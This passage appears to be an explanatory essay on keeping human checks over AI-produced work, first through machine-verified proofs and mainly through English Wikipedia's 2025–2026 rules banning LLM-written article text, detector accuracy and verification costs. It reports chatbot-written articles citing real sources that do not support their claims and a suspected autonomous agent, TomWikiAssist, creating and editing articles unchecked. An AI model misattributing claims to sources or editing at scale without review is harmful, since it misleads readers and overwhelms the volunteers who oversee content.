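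Some authors already use language models while keeping to the established norms. Aaronson describes a November paper on a long-standing problem about networks. GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and the three human authors verified the argument and then simplified it, so they could answer for it in the usual way.

### When people still set the standard

In the case of VP ≠ VNP, people accepted a result without examining its proof, but they had not given up control of what counts as a proof. Mathematicians and programmers wrote Lean's rules, and no model could talk its way past them. This arrangement keeps people in charge of the standard only under certain conditions:

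- Experts read the formal statement and its definitions, and confirm that they say what the printed theorem says.
- The rules and permitted axioms are public, and the producer of a proof cannot change them to suit it.
- People with no stake in the result can rerun the check themselves.
- Enough people understand the subject to notice a bad definition and to revise the rules when necessary.

The first condition takes little effort to meet for a famous theorem, but people can easily neglect it for the hundredth result in a large release. AI models can help with the comparison, but if nobody reads the statement, people no longer know what they have accepted.

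The last condition is the most likely to fail, because checking proofs by machine does not train mathematicians. Gasarch expects that people will eventually read and understand the proofs and write better versions. This is likely for the most important proofs. But if each of OpenAI's 372 results needed four experts for a month, the work would take 124 person-years, and new results keep arriving. Mathematicians will have to choose which proofs are worth understanding, and the field will need people who know enough to choose well.

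## Wikipedia's rules on machine-written text

People have to check the evidence themselves to confirm when a town was founded or what a politician said, because no proof checker can do it. Wikipedia's volunteer editors do this in public, and those on the English edition have also used open discussion to decide how to handle text from language models.

### How editors settle a claim

Wikipedia's editors check whether a reliable published source supports a claim, rather than trying to establish for themselves whether it is true. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, everything in an article must be attributable to such a source. Quotations, and any claim that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, also need a citation in the text. A reader who doubts a sentence can then check it against the source.

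Anyone can remove a claim or dispute it on the article's discussion page. If editors still disagree, they can open a wider discussion, and someone who took no part in it usually writes a closing statement that weighs the arguments. Some discussions end without a decision. In the closing statement on *Article creation at scale*, from Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the closers found a debate about reviewing mass-created articles too close for a clear consensus and listed the main arguments to help future discussions.

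Deleting an article normally requires consensus in a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Administrators, who are editors with extra powers, can skip this discussion only in the cases listed in Wikipedia's speedy deletion policy.

Most readers defer to Wikipedia's articles, but the editors examine claims and set the standard for accepting them. This works only if enough editors have time to check what other people add.

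### From a paused experiment to a ban

Wikipedia's editors first discussed chatbots in December 2022. Their first attempt at a rule failed in October 2023 with an "overwhelming consensus to not promote" the proposal, according to a timeline on Wikipedia. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) quotes an administrator known as Chaotic Enby as saying that people agreed change was needed but found the earlier proposals too vague or too rigid.

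In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, began testing AI-written summaries at the top of articles. Only readers who opted in would see them, according to Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation*. Editors objected that mistakes in the summaries would damage trust in Wikipedia, and the Foundation paused the experiment that month.

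In August 2025 Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to delete some unreviewed machine-written pages immediately. The main grounds for deletion, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, are leftover chatbot phrases, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and citations to sources that do not exist or are unrelated to the subject.

A broader rule, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, followed on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025). Its first version said only that people should not use models to create new articles "from scratch", so it did not cover someone who added ten machine-written paragraphs to an existing article.

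The editors closed this gap on 20 March 2026. Under Wikipedia's revised guideline on writing articles with large language models, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with two exceptions. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* puts the vote at 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2. A few dozen people set the rule for the whole English edition, although anyone could have joined the discussion. Editors of the German edition had passed a stricter ban a month earlier by 208 votes to 108, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

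One of the English exceptions soon narrowed. On 22 March, editors could use a model to suggest "refinements" to their own writing. By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the guideline, the wording had changed to "basic copyedits". The table shows how the main rules now apply.

| Use of a language model | Position on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Writing or rewriting article text, including drafts | Prohibited |
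| Correcting spelling or splitting a long sentence in one's own text | Allowed, if a person reviews each change |
| Translating an article from another language edition | Allowed under separate rules |
| Looking for gaps or contradictions in an article | Allowed |
| Writing comments in discussions | Editors should not do this, and others may hide obvious cases |

Without the rule on comments, a person with a chatbot could fill a debate with arguments that nobody believes, and the other participants would have to answer them. Wiki Education's *Vibe coding and Wikipedia, explained* (2026) notes that editors are more relaxed about AI-assisted programming. This may be partly because running a program exposes many of its faults.

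### Why checking falls behind

Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes running 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, and about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing these.

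The staff expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds cited a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain the information attributed to it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

An editor can identify an invented source with a quick search, but has to read a real one to discover that it does not support the claim. A Taiwanese news report, 林's *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (2026), gives the example of an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The article's machine-written passages cited real German and French documents that were off topic, and the French one described another species.

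Suppose a chatbot writes an article with 20 citations in a minute, and an editor needs five minutes to find and read each source. One person could produce 60 articles in an hour, and editors would need 100 hours to check them. That person would not need to persuade anyone, because unsupported claims would stay on the site if the editors fell behind.

An AI agent, a model that acts by itself, can make this worse. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others in early March 2026. Ellia Lebleu, who proposed the March ban, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". A volunteer who reviews new articles had already complained in 2025 of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", a remark repeated in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*.

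The August 2025 rule could do little about this. If Wiki Education's articles are typical, a search for invented sources would have caught only about a dozen of the 178. The project's information page now describes speedy deletion as "exceptional" for machine-written articles, because its technical conditions are rarely met. This helps explain why editors moved from deleting the worst pages to banning machine-written text altogether.

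The editing software also discourages people from adding such text. Since 24 September 2026, it has warned users of the English edition when they paste in text that carries traces of a major chatbot. Unlike most of the kinds of friction described earlier, this warning appears only when there is a specific reason for doubt.

### How much there is, and how well software finds it

Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped to create about 5% of some 3,000 new English articles from August 2024. Wiki Education's 178 articles are 5.8% of those its participants had created since 2022, but the rate rose each term. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, which looked at articles in general, put the models' influence at about 1% in certain categories. The first two figures predate the bans, and people use chatbots much more now, so neither is a good guide to how much machine-written text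 people currently try to add.

Wiki Education also reports that only 5% of its participants in autumn 2025 added apparently machine-written text to live articles, although earlier trends had pointed to about 25%. It credits its new training and automatic warning emails for the lower figure. They may well have helped, but there was no comparison group, and some participants may have learned to disguise the text.

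All these estimates depend on detection software, which can flag human writing or miss machine writing. Pangram seems to rarely flag ordinary encyclopedia prose by mistake. Almost nobody could have used a chatbot before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and Pangram flagged none of the student work from before then, although it later wrongly flagged some bibliographies and outlines. A research team got the same result with student edits going back to 2015. Neither check was fully independent. Pangram gives Wiki Education free access to its software, and the research team included not only researchers from two universities but also Sage Ross, the Wiki Education chief technology officer who had chosen Pangram.

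The test cannot show how much machine-written text the software misses. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that most of Pangram's high scores for machine-written scholarly text disappeared after another program had reworded the text to seem more human. Detectors also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with a rival, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles and found that their results matched on 88.2%. In 108 of the 118 mismatches, Pangram flagged possible AI use and GPTZero did not, but the comparison does not show which was right.

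Even a good detector would wrongly flag some editors' work as machine-written. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new articles are machine-written, and the detector finds 45 of them but also flags 1% of the other 950. It would wrongly flag about ten articles, so roughly one flag in six would be a mistake. Under English Wikipedia's rules, a high detector score is not a valid reason for speedy deletion, and editors need more evidence than writing style before they can penalise anyone, because some people write like chatbots.

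### Judging text by its origin or its accuracy

Some people think the origin of a text should not matter, because an accurate, well-sourced sentence is just as useful to a reader whether a person or a model wrote it, and editors already have rules for removing inaccurate ones. Wiki Education's staff also initially saw no necessary problem with AI as long as the content was accurate. Even after their review, they let students restore flagged text if the instructor confirmed that it was accurate and found each fact in the cited source.

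The evidence against machine-written text also has a gap. In the Hacker News discussion that ColinWright (2026) opened on *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the commenter crazygringo objected that citations on Wikipedia have always failed to support their claims, and that Wiki Education had checked only the articles Pangram flagged. This criticism is fair, because the staff could also have checked an equal number of unflagged articles without knowing which ones were flagged. It would be surprising if nearly every cited sentence in most of the unflagged articles also lacked support from its source, but nobody has measured the difference.

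Supporters of the ban reply that it is impractical for editors to judge every text on its merits. According to the information page, editors who are almost certain that a model wrote something can remove it without identifying any false or unsupported statement. Anyone who wants to keep it has to show that it complies with the rules. This reverses the deference discussed earlier, because editors reject claims based on their source without assessing the reasons for them.

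Whether this is sensible depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a person needs *w* hours to write a sound article, and *c* hours to check a machine-written one. If a share *s* of the machine-written articles pass, then checking first and writing a replacement for those that fail takes *c* + (1 − *s*)*w* hours on average. This is less than *w* only if

*s* > *c*/*w*

Fewer than a third of Wiki Education's flagged articles passed verification. At that rate, checking an article first saves time only if it takes less than a third as long as writing one. Wiki Education found that verifying such articles would take its staff far longer than researching and writing them themselves, so checking first would not save time even if every article passed.

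That finding may not hold for better text. An editor has to search for other sources when nearly every citation fails, but can check a sound article mostly by reading the sources it cites. The calculation also assumes that someone would otherwise write the article, which may not be true for a neglected subject.

The argument for the ban therefore weakens if models become better at citing sources, or if software makes checking quicker. Ross said in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when linking a particular claim to a particular source (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026). Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026).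 Neither gave an error rate. The articles in Wiki Education's review date from mid-2025 or earlier, so a new review with current models would be better evidence than either opinion.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* calls for software that automatically compares claims with their sources. One volunteer has already built such a tool, though Lebleu warns that it makes mistakes. A tool like this could also help with human writing, which would weaken the case for treating human and machine-written text differently.

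Some editors would want a ban even then. Barkeep49, a prominent editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write their content, and IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim of protecting a "purely human-written corpus". The reason is partly practical, because developers train language models on Wikipedia, and if models also wrote it, their mistakes could end up in their training data.

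A later rule goes some way towards reconciling the two sides. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may undo a series of edits without reviewing them if the person who made them has a history of using AI. That person must also meet one of these conditions:

- administrators have blocked them for using AI;
- they have become inactive;
- they admit using AI and agree to the clean-up;
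- other editors have agreed in a discussion that removal is appropriate.

If that person is the only significant author of a page, editors can propose deleting it. If no one objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the case. Anyone can restore the text, but they must first review it closely against its sources, fix what is wrong and take responsibility for it.

So someone who wants to keep machine-written text has to check it, and the text can stay if it is accurate. This seems reasonable because it spares the volunteers who find the text that work. The main drawback is that good text will disappear when nobody cares enough to check it.

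### Sources that are themselves machine-written

The rules help ensure that cited sources support the claims in an article, but they offer much less protection when a model wrote the source. An editor who looks up the citation will find that it supports the claim. Checking the citation works only if somebody examined the claim before publishing the source, much as Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence.

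*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Wikipedia editors can therefore no longer assume that a person wrote or checked a web source. Many of these pages may still be accurate, and the estimate includes text that a model only edited.

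The French news site Next identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. More than 30,000 Wikipedia references came from 2,187 of those sites, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026).

English Wikipedia's editors treat machine-written works as unreliable sources unless a reputable publisher has checked them for accuracy. They can apply this rule to a whole website at once. In the French case there were about 14 references per site, so judging sites would take far fewer decisions than judging references. But the rule is hard to apply to an established newspaper that uses AI without disclosing it, and anyone can quickly start a new website when editors reject an old one.

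Machine-written text can also enter Wikipedia through translation, which the ban permits. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes contractors for a group called OKA who were told to copy text into Gemini or ChatGPT and then review the suggestions. They were also told not to change any content without checking it, but errors still reached articles. To catch such an error, an editor may have to read the original article and its sources in another language, which fewer volunteers can do.
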